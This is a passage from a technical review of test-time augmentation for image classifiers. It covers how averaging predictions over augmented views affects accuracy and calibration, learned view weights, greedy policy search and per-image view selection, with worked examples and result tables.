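Whether lower confidence is an improvement depends on how confident the predictions were before averaging. Suppose a two-class classifier makes a prediction from each of three views of an image, and the predictions from each view are right on 80 percent of images. All three predictions agree on 70 percent of images and are right on 90 percent of those. On the other 30 percent, two predictions agree and the third differs, and the majority is right 70 percent of the time. The table gives the confidence of the averaged prediction when every view has a confidence of 0.80 and when every view has a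 confidence of 0.95.

| Images | Share | Accuracy of average | Confidence, views at 0.80 | Confidence, views at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All views agree | 70% | 90% | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Views split two to one | 30% | 70% | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| All | 100% | 84% | 0.74 | 0.86 |

Views with a confidence of 0.80 are perfectly calibrated, since they are right 80 percent of the time. Averaging them raises accuracy to 84 percent but lowers mean confidence to 0.74, so the ECE rises from zero to 0.10. Views with a confidence of 0.95 are overconfident, with an ECE of 0.15. Averaging them also raises accuracy by four points, but it lowers the ECE to 0.05.

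Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, calculated how much underconfidence averaging produces with two classes. They subtract the mean of $p(1-p)$ from the Brier score, which gives zero for a calibrated model and a negative number for an underconfident one. The averaged prediction's score equals the mean score of the individual predictions minus twice their variance, averaged over images. Averaging calibrated predictions therefore always produces underconfidence by this measure, unless the predictions are identical. In the calibrated example, the views differ only on the split images, where they give the majority class probabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2. The variance is 0.08 on those images, which make up 30 percent of the total, so the score falls from zero to −0.048.

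This supports Ashukha and colleagues' explanation that the extreme crops cause the problem. A crop that shows a patch of grass next to a dog will often produce a different prediction from one that shows the dog, so extreme crops increase the variance between views. The network may also be less confident on each of these crops. Deep ensembles on the centre crop were already close to their best temperature, so they had little overconfidence for the crops to offset. Milder crops removed the problem in the study's experiments, and the researchers note that TTA often improves calibration. They still recommend the extreme crops when temperature scaling will follow, because the final performance can be much better.

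The convexity result from the first section still holds, so the log-loss of an average cannot exceed the mean log-loss of the predictions in it. But an ensemble on the centre crop uses better inputs than an ensemble on random crops. The same example can reproduce the reversal. Suppose the centre crop's predictions are calibrated, with a confidence of 0.93 on half the images and 0.71 on the other half. Its accuracy is 82 percent and its log-loss is 0.428. The average of the three calibrated views is more accurate, at 84 percent, but has a worse log-loss of 0.443. Its best temperature is about 0.61, which raises the confidences of 0.80 and 0.60 to about 0.91 and 0.66. This lowers the log-loss to 0.412, better than the centre crop's, and the ECE from 0.10 to about 0.016. The centre crop gains nothing from temperature scaling because it is already calibrated.

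### Averaging first, calibrating second

In the example, fitting a temperature to each view before averaging would not help, because each view is already calibrated. Its best temperature is 1, so the average stays underconfident. Rahaman and Thiery therefore recommend averaging first and then fitting one temperature to the result. In several of their experiments on small training sets, this roughly halved the ECE of standard deep ensembles. Their formula raises each averaged probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one, so it doesn't need the logits.

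*On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) also warns that individually calibrated networks can form an underconfident ensemble. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) found that deep ensembles forecasting El Niño were underconfident, mostly at short range, where their log-loss and Brier scores were also worse than expected. Temperature scaling corrected both problems.

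The confidence inequality does not cover TTA methods that average logits instead of probabilities, and these can raise confidence above that of the typical view. For example, if a class has a probability of 0.50 under one view and 0.98 under another, averaging the probabilities gives 0.74, while averaging the logits gives 0.875.

### Learned weights that preserve the predicted class

Conde, Barros and colleagues (2023), in *Approaching Test Time Augmentation in the Context of Uncertainty Calibration*, used TTA to correct confidence while leaving every predicted class unchanged. Their method combines the logits from flipped, cropped, brightened and contrast-adjusted copies, using weights learned on 1,000 labelled validation images. It then blends the result $\hat p$ with the single-pass prediction $p_0$:

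$$p = (1-\omega)\,p_0 + \omega\,\hat p.$$

The learned value of $\omega$ is an upper limit. If the blend would change the predicted class of an image, the algorithm lowers $\omega$ in steps of 0.01 until the original class ranks first again. The V-ATTA version learns one weight per type of transformation, while M-ATTA learns one for each combination of transformation type and class.

This rule prevents averaging from making correct predictions wrong, but it also prevents averaging from correcting errors. The two worked images from the first section show both effects when $\hat p$ is the equal average of the two transformed views. On Image 2, where plain averaging made a correct prediction wrong, $\omega$ has to stay below one third, so the prediction remains correct with a confidence of at least 0.475. On Image 1, where plain averaging corrected an error, $\omega$ has to stay below about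 0.14, so the prediction remains wrong.

Conde and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the Aerial Image Dataset (AID), a collection of aerial photographs:

| Method | ECE, CIFAR-10 | ECE, CIFAR-100 | ECE, AID | Log-loss, CIFAR-10 | Log-loss, CIFAR-100 | Log-loss, AID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.037 | 0.133 | 0.031 | 0.236 | 1.213 | 0.305 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.012 | 0.024 | 0.030 | 0.191 | 1.021 | 0.262 |
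| Histogram binning | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.261 | 1.423 | 0.338 |
| V-ATTA | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.171 | 0.957 | 0.137 |
| M-ATTA | 0.009 | 0.027 | 0.023 | 0.180 | 1.004 | 0.130 |

V-ATTA had a lower log-loss than temperature scaling on all three datasets, and the difference was largest on AID. Histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with a value fitted for its bin, had the lowest ECE on CIFAR-100 and AID, but its log-loss was higher than the uncorrected network's on all three datasets. This is an example of the weakness of ECE that Ashukha and colleagues described.

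M-ATTA can overfit because of its extra weights. By Brier score and log-loss, it scored better than V-ATTA on the validation images of every dataset but worse on the CIFAR test images. With roughly 2,500 to 4,000 validation images, it overtook V-ATTA on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100, where it has ten times as many class weights.

Both versions remained poorly calibrated on unfamiliar images. When Conde and colleagues replaced the AID test photographs with aerial photographs from another collection, the ECE was 0.306 without correction, 0.190 with V-ATTA and 0.200 with temperature scaling. The main comparison also omits plain averaging followed by temperature scaling, so it doesn't show how much the learned weights contribute beyond a simpler use of the same views.

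### A calibrator fitted on untransformed images

Hekler, Brinker and Buettner (2023), in *Test Time Augmentation Meets Post-hoc Calibration*, fitted temperature scaling and three other standard calibration methods on untransformed validation images. At test time, they averaged the logits of the original image and four randomly altered copies, then applied the fitted calibration to the mean instead of to the original image's logits. They tested nine convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the task of telling melanomas from benign moles.

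Adding the views improved accuracy, Brier score and log-loss on all three datasets with all four correction methods. With temperature scaling, accuracy on the skin images rose from 85.1 to 86.9 percent, and log-loss fell from 0.343 to 0.317. But the ECE rose from 2.7 to 3.3 percent, and it also rose with the other three correction methods. These increases are smaller than the variation between networks, so they may be due to chance. They could also result from the order of the steps, because a temperature that suits single-pass logits may not suit the mean of five. Refitting the correction on averaged validation predictions would test this, but it would require running the network on views of the validation images.

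Hekler and colleagues also examined a use of confidence that matters in a clinic, where a model keeps its confident diagnoses and refers the others to a dermatologist. They applied a ResNet-34 trained on images from Barcelona, Vienna and Queensland to 830 images from New York:

| Confidence threshold | Method | Diagnoses kept | Accuracy of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | No correction | 760 | 72.6% |
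| 0.80 | Temperature scaling | 540 | 75.2% |
| 0.80 | Temperature scaling and TTA | 540 | 78.7% |
| 0.95 | No correction | 666 | 74.3% |
| 0.95 | Temperature scaling | 130 | 83.8% |
| 0.95 | Temperature scaling and TTA | 119 | 85.7% |

At a threshold of 0.80, TTA made about 19 more of the 540 kept diagnoses correct without sending more patients to the dermatologist. The network was still overconfident, since diagnoses with confidence above 0.95 should be right more than 95 percent of the time. These figures come from one network and one hospital. However, the Brier score and log-loss, averaged over all nine networks, also improved on the New York and Sydney images.

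### Measurements from 2026

A study of CT scans fits the prediction that averaging helps poorly calibrated models most. In *Improving Calibration of Black-Box Radiology AI Using Test-Time Augmentation*, Le, Paschali and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained CT model for two diagnoses and averaged its predictions over the original scan and 18 altered copies. For pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, the ECE fell from 0.239 to 0.161. For bleeding inside the skull, where the model was already fairly well calibrated, the ECE rose from 0.051 to 0.058. That rise is well within the variation between the three training runs, so the evidence for harm is weak.

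Learned weights did better on both tasks. V-ATTA reached an ECE of 0.129 for embolism and 0.030 for bleeding. The researchers' own method, DualTTA, reached 0.109 and 0.029. It learns a weight for each individual copy and changes the predicted class only when the combined prediction's confidence exceeds the original's by more than 0.10. Temperature scaling alone gave 0.242 and 0.032, so it nearly matched the learned weights on bleeding but did not improve calibration on embolism.

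The embolism result is less useful than the drop in ECE suggests. About 24 percent of the scans showed an embolism, so a model that gave every patient a probability of 0.24 would have a Brier score of about 0.18, assuming the usual two-class definition. The unmodified model scored 0.231 and DualTTA scored 0.185, so better calibration brought the model roughly level with a constant guess by this measure. TTA also did not consistently improve the model's ability to rank patients with an embolism above those without one.

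Le and colleagues say temperature scaling can't be used with commercial systems that output only probabilities. But Rahaman and Thiery's version needs only probabilities, so a hospital with labelled scans could apply it to the averaged output. The CT study compares temperature scaling with TTA but does not report results for the two combined. *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (2026) also measured changes in ECE, on small medical images where TTA lowered accuracy.

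There is little evidence on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The three main studies here, from 2020 and 2023, all used convolutional networks. To improve the calibration of vision-language models, which match images with text, *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (2026) uses several views to set a target confidence and then adjusts the model's prompt towards it. This is test-time adaptation rather than TTA. The confidence inequality holds for any architecture, but whether averaging improves a particular transformer's calibration depends on how overconfident its predictions on the views are and how much they disagree.

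## Which predictions averaging changes: the ImageNet and Flowers-102 study

In the 2021 version of their study, Shanmugam and colleagues separately counted the predictions that averaging corrected and those it made wrong, and looked at the images involved. They then tried to prevent the new errors by learning how much weight to give each view.

### Two policies and four networks

The standard policy makes 30 views of each image by combining two orientations (original and mirrored), five crops (the centre and the corners) and three scales (the original size and enlargements of 4 and 10 percent). The expanded policy makes 128 views, each with a single transformation. Eight transformations, such as inverting the colours or flipping the image upside down, have one setting each. Twelve others, such as rotation, blur and brightness, are each applied at ten strengths.

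The main experiments used four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet with random crops and flips: MobileNetV2, InceptionV3, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. For Flowers-102, which contains photographs of 102 kinds of flower, the researchers retrained only the last layer of each network, on 1,020 images. They also tested two small networks on CIFAR-100 and STL-10, which contain smaller photographs. In this study, plain averaging means averaging the logits, not the probabilities.

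The 30-view policy raised ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet from 69.37 to 71.02 percent, but a little over one third of the labels it changed became wrong. If that share was 35 percent and excludes images that the network got wrong both times, averaging corrected the labels of about 3.6 percent of all images and introduced errors on about 1.9 percent. The net gain of 1.65 points would then come from changes to about one image in 18.

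Averaging changed far fewer predictions on Flowers-102. The flowers are usually centred and photographed from a similar angle, so cropping and flipping the images makes less difference.

In *When and Why Test-Time Augmentation Works*, the study's 2020 preprint, Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues also measured how often the predicted class for each view matched the one for the original image. Networks whose predictions matched more often gained less from averaging. On ImageNet, InceptionV3 gained the most, 2.79 points, and ResNet-50, which was less sensitive to the transformations, gained the least, 1.13 points. This fits the argument that a perfectly invariant model gains nothing, although the comparison covers only four networks. Predictions for mirror images matched those for the original more often than predictions for any other view did.

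### Crops, scale and missing parts

Many of the changed ImageNet predictions involve an object and one of its parts, or a container and its contents. For one photograph labelled "palace", averaging changed the prediction to "dome". A corner crop can contain a dome without most of the palace, so the policy favours small or off-centre objects. The same tendency can correct an error if the label names the smaller object, as it might for a plate of guacamole or a lamp with a lampshade. Similar changes occur in photographs that contain two unrelated classes, such as a piano and a trombone.

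Zooming in makes two classes harder to tell apart when they look alike except for their size. Leatherback turtles differ from terrapins partly in size, and enlarging the photograph obscures that difference. An enlarged Egyptian cat is also easier to mistake for a tabby, because fur fills most of the image.

On Flowers-102, averaging helped most on roses and least on bougainvilleas. Crops of a rose still show the texture of its petals, which distinguishes it from flowers of similar colour or shape. A bougainvillea's white stamen is small, and a crop can miss it. Before averaging, ResNet-50 was equally accurate on primulas and sword lilies, but averaging improved accuracy only on the primulas, whose texture, scale and colour vary less from picture to picture.

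These explanations come from inspecting examples. Shanmugam and colleagues don't report how many changes each one accounts for, or whether the new errors disappear when they remove the crops from the policy. But the weights they later learned support the explanation about zooming. For all four networks on ImageNet, those weights excluded every view enlarged by 10 percent.

### Evidence from single classes

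Separate evidence indicates that the same crop suits some classes but not others. *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun, 2022) tested six pretrained ImageNet networks on crops of decreasing size. The networks recognized some classes from crops covering only 8 percent of the picture, while accuracy on other classes began to fall at about 50 percent. The same classes lost accuracy in all six networks, so an ensemble of them would share the weakness. The networks' weights were fixed, as in TTA, but the study scored predictions on single crops rather than averaging them across crops.

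Most of their study concerns augmentation during training. Training a ResNet-50 with random crops raised its average accuracy on ImageNet but lowered its accuracy on barn spiders from 68 to 46 percent.

Part of this harm comes from the labels. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, rescored such networks with labels that allow several correct answers per image. For the 50 classes that strong cropping hurt most, the average drop in accuracy shrank from 5 percentage points to 1. For barn spiders, the strongest cropping now gave the best accuracy. Of the confusions on the most affected classes, 53 percent were between similar categories, such as frying pans and woks, and 21 percent were between objects that often appear together. Another 16 percent were between labels with nearly the same meaning, such as "sunglass"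 and "sunglasses", and 10 percent were between unrelated objects, such as bath towels and pillows.

A similar correction would probably reduce the number of predictions counted as newly wrong under TTA, because some of them name an object that is in the photograph, such as the dome of a palace. Mistaking a turtle for a terrapin would still count as an error.

Cropping, however, biases predictions in different directions during training and testing. During training, a crop that shows only the wheel of a car is still labelled "car", so the network learns to call wheels cars. At test time, a crop that shows only the dome of a palace pushes the prediction towards the dome. A class that cropping harms in training is therefore not necessarily harmed by cropping in TTA.

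Kirichenko and colleagues also found that it matters which classes are cropped less heavily. They reduced cropping for 50 classes that attracted more false predictions, the equivalent of "car" in the example. Accuracy on the classes that had lost accuracy rose from 53.93 to 56.34 percent, while overall accuracy fell from 76.79 to 76.68 percent. Balestriero and colleagues had instead stopped cropping the harmed classes themselves, which didn't help.

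### One weight per view, or per view and class

If some views mislead the network, a weighted average can rely on them less. Let $z_{m,c}(x)$ be the logit of class $c$ on view $m$ of image $x$. Shanmugam and colleagues proposed two versions of the combined score:

$$g_c(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \theta_m\, z_{m,c}(x) \quad \text{(AugTTA)}, \qquad g_c(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \theta_{m,c}\, z_{m,c}(x) \quad \text{(ClassTTA)}.$$

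AugTTA has one weight per view. ClassTTA has one for each combination of view and class. Gradient descent chooses the weights that minimize the mean log-loss on $n$ labelled images:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(g(x_i)\bigr)_{y_i}, \qquad \theta \ge 0.$$

After each step, the algorithm sets any negative weight to zero. Shanmugam and colleagues added this constraint to make each weight easy to interpret as the importance of its view. It also prevents the large weights of opposite sign that had discouraged Howard from learning weights in 2013.

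Suppose the original photograph of a palace gives logits of 3 for "palace" and 2 for "dome", and a crop gives 1 and 3. Equal weights of 0.5 produce scores of 2.0 and 2.5, so the prediction is "dome". AugTTA weights of 0.7 for the original and 0.3 for the crop produce 2.4 and 2.3, which restores "palace". But these weights apply to every image, including those where the crop is more informative. ClassTTA could lower only the crop's weight for "dome" to 0.2 and keep the other weights at 0.5, which gives scores of 2.0 and 1.6 and also restores "palace".

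This flexibility requires labelled data. With 30 views, AugTTA has 30 weights on any dataset, while ClassTTA has 3,060 on Flowers-102 and 30,000 on ImageNet. The researchers used 40 percent of each dataset's test images to fit the weights, 10 percent to choose between AugTTA and ClassTTA, and 50 percent to measure accuracy. On ImageNet, that left 20,000 images for fitting, or 20 per class.

### Where the learned weights helped

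The table gives accuracy in percent. "Learned" is whichever version the algorithm chose on the held-out 10 percent. The single-pass figures come from separate runs for each policy and differ slightly.

| Dataset | Network | Single pass | Mean, 30 views | Learned, 30 views | Single pass | Mean, 128 views | Learned, 128 views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers-102 | MobileNetV2 | 90.28 | 90.47 | 92.62 | 90.94 | 91.14 | 92.49 |
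| Flowers-102 | InceptionV3 | 89.28 | 90.07 | 91.16 | 89.17 | 89.20 | 91.02 |
| Flowers-102 | ResNet-18 | 89.78 | 90.21 | 91.02 | 89.20 | 89.47 | 89.78 |
| Flowers-102 | ResNet-50 | 91.72 | 91.96 | 92.02 | 92.37 | 92.48 | 93.29 |
| ImageNet | MobileNetV2 | 71.38 | 72.69 | 72.43 | 71.18 | 71.84 | 72.57 |
| ImageNet | InceptionV3 | 69.66 | 72.45 | 72.79 | 69.51 | 70.85 | 71.02 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 69.37 | 71.02 | 71.06 | 69.62 | 70.11 | 70.89 |
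| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 75.78 | 76.91 | 76.75 | 75.53 | 75.87 | 76.36 |
| CIFAR-100 | 7-layer | 74.15 | 75.48 | 75.92 | 74.37 | 73.41 | 73.18 |
| STL-10 | 5-layer | 77.92 | 78.58 | 78.52 | 78.04 | 79.02 | 79.27 |

MobileNetV2 improved the most on Flowers-102, where plain averaging of 30 views added 0.19 points and learned weights added 2.34. Nearly all of the gain from learned weights came from the class-specific version. The study's supplement reports the two versions separately, with AugTTA reaching 90.71 percent and ClassTTA, the class-specific version, reaching 92.48.

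It isn't clear how much of that gain comes from using multiple views. Even with a single view, ClassTTA would multiply each class's logit by its own weight, which can correct a network's tendency to predict one flower too often. A version fitted on the original images alone would have measured the gain from these weights, but the study doesn't include one.

On Flowers-102, the learned weights also depend on labelled images that the plain average doesn't use. The algorithm used about 2,400 of the roughly 6,000 test images to fit the weights and another 600 to choose the version, while the network's last layer had been trained on 1,020 images. Retraining that layer on all the labelled images might have helped as much or more, and it would have needed only one pass per image at test time. In the supplement, Shanmugam and colleagues tried to predict the best weights from each image. This did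 no better than the simple average, and they concluded that someone with abundant labels would probably do better to train the model further.

In the study, MobileNetV2 with learned weights also beat a single pass through ResNet-50 on Flowers-102, with about 3.4 million parameters against 23 million. This could be useful on a device with little memory, but the smaller network needed 30 passes, and the larger one didn't get the extra labels.

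On ImageNet with 30 views, learned weights scored higher than the mean for InceptionV3 and ResNet-18 and lower for MobileNetV2 and ResNet-50. The ResNet-18 difference of 0.04 points is smaller than the variation between test samples. MobileNetV2 scored 0.26 points lower than with the mean because the algorithm selected ClassTTA. AugTTA would have scored 72.74, about the same as the mean.

Shanmugam and colleagues report that their method beat all the alternatives in 42 of 50 trials with the 30-view policy, with a p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁷. The trials use five random samples of the test images for each of ten combinations of dataset and network. The five samples for each combination share images and are used to test the same network, so the trials aren't independent and the p-value overstates the evidence.

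### More views, smaller gains

The 128-view policy takes about four times as many passes as the 30-view policy, but plain averaging over it improved accuracy by at most about half as much on every ImageNet network. On CIFAR-100, it lowered accuracy from 74.37 to 73.41 percent. The ImageNet networks were trained only with crops and flips, while many of the 128 views contain other changes, such as inverted colours.

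Learned weights were more useful here because there were more views to exclude. They beat the mean on all four ImageNet networks, by 0.17 to 0.78 points. For ResNet-50, AugTTA gave positive weights to only 37 of the 128 views, so a user could skip the other 91. Some of the useful views, including blurred ones, used transformations absent from training. But ResNet-50 still gained less over its single pass from the 37 weighted views than from a plain average of the standard 30.

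On CIFAR-100, the learned weights reached only 73.18 percent, below the single pass. AugTTA also fell below the single pass there, but overfitting is an unlikely explanation because AugTTA had only 128 weights to fit. The policy includes views almost identical to the original, so some choice of weights would have nearly reproduced the single-pass prediction. The algorithm may have stopped too early, or it may have lowered the log-loss at the expense of accuracy. Greedy policy search, which selects a few views and averages them equally, reached 75.07 percent.

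ClassTTA overfit on ImageNet with 128 views and 1,000 classes, where it had to fit 128,000 weights on 20,000 images. ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 69.62 percent with a single pass to 63.33 percent with ClassTTA. Shanmugam and colleagues write that ClassTTA brought moderate improvements on ImageNet with the 128-view policy, but their supplement shows losses for all four networks. Conde and colleagues' M-ATTA, which also has class-specific weights, later had the same problem on a smaller scale.

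### Later uses of weighted views

Le and colleagues tested AugTTA in their 2026 study of CT scans, adapting it to combine probabilities instead of logits. For pulmonary embolism, it produced an ECE of 0.159, almost the same as the 0.161 from equal weights. For bleeding inside the skull, it lowered the ECE from 0.058 to 0.043. With AugTTA, the embolism model had a 0.635 probability of ranking a random patient with an embolism above one without, compared with 0.651 for a single pass.

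Other researchers limit the harm with simpler rules. In *Intelligent Multi-View Test Time Augmentation*, Ozturk, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024) choose one transformation for each class based on the model's uncertainty, and apply TTA only when that uncertainty passes a threshold. They report an average accuracy gain of 1.73 percent over single-view prediction. *Test-Time Augmentation for Pose-invariant Face Recognition* (2025) describes a system that adds synthetic views of a face but gives the real images a fixed weight of 0.75 because of the risk of newly wrong predictions. *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction* (2025) also uses weights fitted by log-loss, in a method that outputs a set of possible classes.

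### Conflicting evidence on training data

In their 2021 paper, Shanmugam and colleagues report a correlation of 0.95 (p = 0.04) between the gain from TTA and the number of training examples per class. They suggest that a network needs many examples of a class to learn the invariances that TTA exploits. But the study covers only four datasets. A correlation of 0.95 among four points has a p-value of about 0.05, so the calculation probably used one point per dataset. The datasets also differ in image size, number of classes and how consistently the photographs show their subjects, and any of these differences could produce the correlation.

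A more direct test in the 2020 preprint gave the opposite result. Shanmugam and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50 on Flowers-102 with increasing amounts of data and measured the gain from the 30-view policy each time. The gain shrank as the training set grew and was close to zero once they had added 60 to 70 percent more images. They concluded that TTA works best when training data is limited. The experiment covers only one network and one dataset, but it holds the classes and the type of photograph constant, so it is better evidence about the effect of training data than the correlation across four datasets.

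## Choosing transformations by search: greedy policy search and predicted loss

Shanmugam and colleagues' learned weights excluded 91 of 128 views for ResNet-50, but a person still had to choose the original 128. *Greedy Policy Search* (Molchanov, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2020) started from a much larger pool of about 1,000 candidate transformations and used an algorithm to select a few. The chosen views have equal weight in the average.

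A candidate is a short sequence of image operations with fixed strengths, such as a 12-degree rotation followed by a contrast change. For CIFAR, the pool held 500 candidates with strong operations (rotations of up to 60 degrees, for example), 500 with milder ones and 101 that leave the image almost unchanged. The algorithm runs the trained network once on every validation image under every candidate and stores the predictions. It then builds the policy one view at a time. At step $t$ it picks

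$$s_t = \arg\max_{s \in S}\; \mathrm{CLL}\!\left(\frac{t-1}{t}\,\bar p_{t-1} + \frac{1}{t}\,p_s\right),$$

where $S$ is the pool, $\bar p_{t-1}$ is the average prediction of the views chosen so far, $p_s$ is the stored prediction for candidate $s$, and CLL is the calibrated log-likelihood on the validation images. Choosing 20 views from 1,000 candidates means scoring 20,000 averages of stored numbers, without running the network again. Scoring every possible set of 20 would take more than $10^{41}$ averages.

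### One step on a toy pool

Suppose there are two classes and ten validation images. The policy has one view so far, which gives the true class a probability of 0.70 on images 1 to 8 and 0.30 on images 9 and 10. The pool has three candidates. Each cell with three numbers gives the probability of the true class on images 1 to 8, image 9 and image 10, in that order.

| Candidate added | Candidate's prediction | New average | Accuracy | Log-loss | Calibrated log-loss |
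|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.70 / 0.30 / 0.30 | 80% | 0.526 | 0.500 |
| A | 0.90 / 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.80 / 0.20 / 0.20 | 80% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| B | 0.55 / 0.95 / 0.45 | 0.625 / 0.625 / 0.375 | 90% | 0.521 | 0.325 |
| C | 0.55 / 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.625 / 0.625 / 0.175 | 90% | 0.597 | 0.585 |

Greedy policy search adds B. Selecting by plain log-likelihood would have added A, which only makes the policy more confident in both its correct answers and its mistakes. Temperature scaling can do that without an extra pass, so A doesn't improve calibrated log-loss. B corrects image 9 but lowers the confidence of the averaged prediction to 0.625. A temperature of about 0.23 raises that confidence to 0.90, which matches the accuracy. C also corrects image 9, so it gives the same accuracy as B, but it is far more confident in its mistake on image 10.

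In the next step, the average of the first two views has a weight of two thirds and the new candidate one third. B stays in the pool, and picking it again would increase its weight. But the algorithm never revises an earlier choice, so it can miss transformations that help only in combination. In Kimura and Bondell's experiment with handwritten digits, adding one rotation lowered accuracy, but adding two opposite rotations raised it. A search that adds one view at a time is unlikely to pick the first rotation.

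### Why accuracy and plain log-likelihood do worse

Molchanov and colleagues repeated the search on CIFAR-100 with each of the three objectives, keeping the pool and the number of views the same:

| Search objective | Accuracy, VGG-16 | Accuracy, ResNet-110 | Accuracy, WideResNet | Calibrated log-loss, VGG-16 | Calibrated log-loss, ResNet-110 | Calibrated log-loss, WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
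| Accuracy | 81.17% | 83.01% | 85.71% | 0.837 | 0.691 | 0.661 |
| Log-likelihood | 81.89% | 83.55% | 86.22% | 0.640 | 0.560 | 0.489 |
| Calibrated log-likelihood | 82.21% | 83.54% | 86.44% | 0.623 | 0.552 | 0.479 |

Choosing policies by accuracy gave the lowest accuracy on all three networks. For ResNet-110 and WideResNet, these policies also had a worse calibrated log-loss than a single pass, which scored 0.626 and 0.636 respectively. The researchers attributed this to noise. The validation set had 5,000 images, and late in a search for 100 views, a new view has a weight of about one hundredth and changes very few labels. With roughly a thousand candidates, the one with the highest accuracy probably leads by chance on a handful of images.

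Plain log-likelihood came closer, with accuracy 0.32 points lower on VGG-16, 0.22 points lower on WideResNet and practically the same on ResNet-110. It falls short because averaging lowers confidence. For every network, the best temperature fell as the policy grew, because an average over more views needs more sharpening. Plain log-likelihood fixes the temperature at 1, so it penalizes varied views for underconfidence that is easy to correct. When the researchers varied the strength of randomly drawn transformations, it favoured very mild ones.

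### Accuracy on ImageNet

For ImageNet, the researchers searched on half of the 50,000 validation images and tested on the other half. The ResNet-50 has a higher baseline accuracy than the one in Shanmugam and colleagues' study because its developers trained it with much heavier augmentation. EfficientNet is a family of convolutional networks of different sizes, and B5 is larger than B2. All figures are accuracy in percent.

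| Views | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B2 | EfficientNet-B5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre crop | 79.21 | 80.43 | 83.78 |
| 5 fixed crops | 80.00 | 81.50 | 84.26 |
| 10 fixed crops | 80.07 | 81.65 | 84.28 |
| 5 random crops | 79.82 | 81.22 | 84.08 |
| 20 random crops | 80.63 | 82.04 | 84.54 |
| 5 searched views | 80.42 | 81.68 | 84.20 |
| 10 searched views | 80.69 | 82.09 | 84.44 |
| 20 searched views | 80.93 | 82.23 | 84.62 |

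Twenty views chosen by search raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 1.72 percentage points over the centre crop, while 20 random crops with flips raised it by 1.42. Search therefore added about 75 correct answers over random crops on the 25,000 test images. For EfficientNet-B5 it added about 20, which may be due to chance.

The search is more useful for saving passes. Five searched views of ResNet-50 beat ten fixed crops, and ten searched views matched 20 random crops. With EfficientNet-B5, however, five searched views were slightly less accurate than five fixed crops, although their calibrated log-loss was lower (0.600 against 0.614).

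The search requires 25,000 labelled images and about 25 million forward passes, as many as 20 rounds through the ImageNet training set. It runs only once, and afterwards a searched view takes no more compute than any other. Using a better network may still be the better choice. One pass through EfficientNet-B5 was 1.55 points more accurate than 20 searched views through B2, and a user with enough compute for 20 passes through the smaller network can probably run one through the larger.

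### Reusing the training policy, or another model's

An alternative that takes less computation is to reuse the transformations that the network saw in training. Molchanov and colleagues tested this with RandAugment, a training method that applies a few random operations from a list at a chosen strength. On ImageNet, EfficientNet-B2 was less accurate with its own training policy than with random scaling, cropping and flipping, even when predictions were averaged over many views.

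The WideResNet results on CIFAR-100 suggest why. A single pass scored 84.06 percent.

| Views | Random crops and flips | Training policy | Strength tuned for testing | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85.21% | 82.46% | 84.15% | 85.22% |
| 10 | 85.36% | 84.64% | 85.20% | 85.89% |
| 100 | 85.53% | 86.12% | 86.07% | 86.38% |

Views from the training policy are poor individually but varied. Averaging five of them did worse than no averaging, but averaging 100 did better than averaging 100 crops. A badly distorted image can help the network learn during training, but at test time it only adds a bad prediction that many other views have to outweigh. On CIFAR-10, a single pass was already right on about 97 or 98 percent of images. There, the training policy was worse than crops even with 100 views, and searched views were no more accurate than crops.

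On CIFAR-100, the search's lead over random crops grew from almost nothing with five views to 0.85 points with 100, but for ResNet-50 on ImageNet it shrank from 0.60 points with five views to 0.30 with 20. Random ImageNet crops can miss most of the object, so a short policy probably gains from avoiding the worst ones. CIFAR crops are mild, so there are few bad ones to avoid, but a long policy can gain from more variety.

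A network's training affects how much variety it tolerates. For networks trained only with crops and flips, the search picked operations at almost half the strength and chose the unaltered image much more often. The resulting policies still beat test-time crops and flips on CIFAR-100.

Reusing policies across models considerably reduces the computation needed for search. Molchanov and colleagues applied policies found for one combination of CIFAR dataset and network to the others. The reused policies usually had a somewhat worse calibrated log-likelihood than policies searched for the new combination, but they beat random crops and flips in every case. Keeping the same dataset mattered more than keeping the same network. On ImageNet, policies found for ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B2 and EfficientNet-B5 all beat ten crops and random crops on EfficientNet-L2, a much larger network. A policy found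 for one WideResNet also improved an ensemble of five, though less than a policy searched for the ensemble itself.

A user with a large network can therefore search for a policy on a small one, or use a published policy, which requires no labels. The evidence covers only everyday photographs. The researchers did not transfer policies between CIFAR and ImageNet because the two use different preprocessing. Policies would need to be tested separately on X-rays or satellite images.

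### Predicting the best view for each image

A searched policy applies the same views to every image, although a dark photograph and a noisy one probably need different treatment. Kim, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Learning Loss for Test-Time Augmentation*, trained a second, small network to choose the views for each image. This network, an EfficientNet-B0 modified to use features from several of its layers, takes the original image and outputs 12 numbers, one for each transformation. The transformations include leaving the image unchanged, rotating it by 20 degrees either way, zooming in or out, changing its colour or contrast, and blurring or sharpening it. Each number predicts the main classifier's loss on that version of the image, relative to the other versions. The classifier then runs only on the k versions with the lowest predicted losses, and the user averages its outputs.

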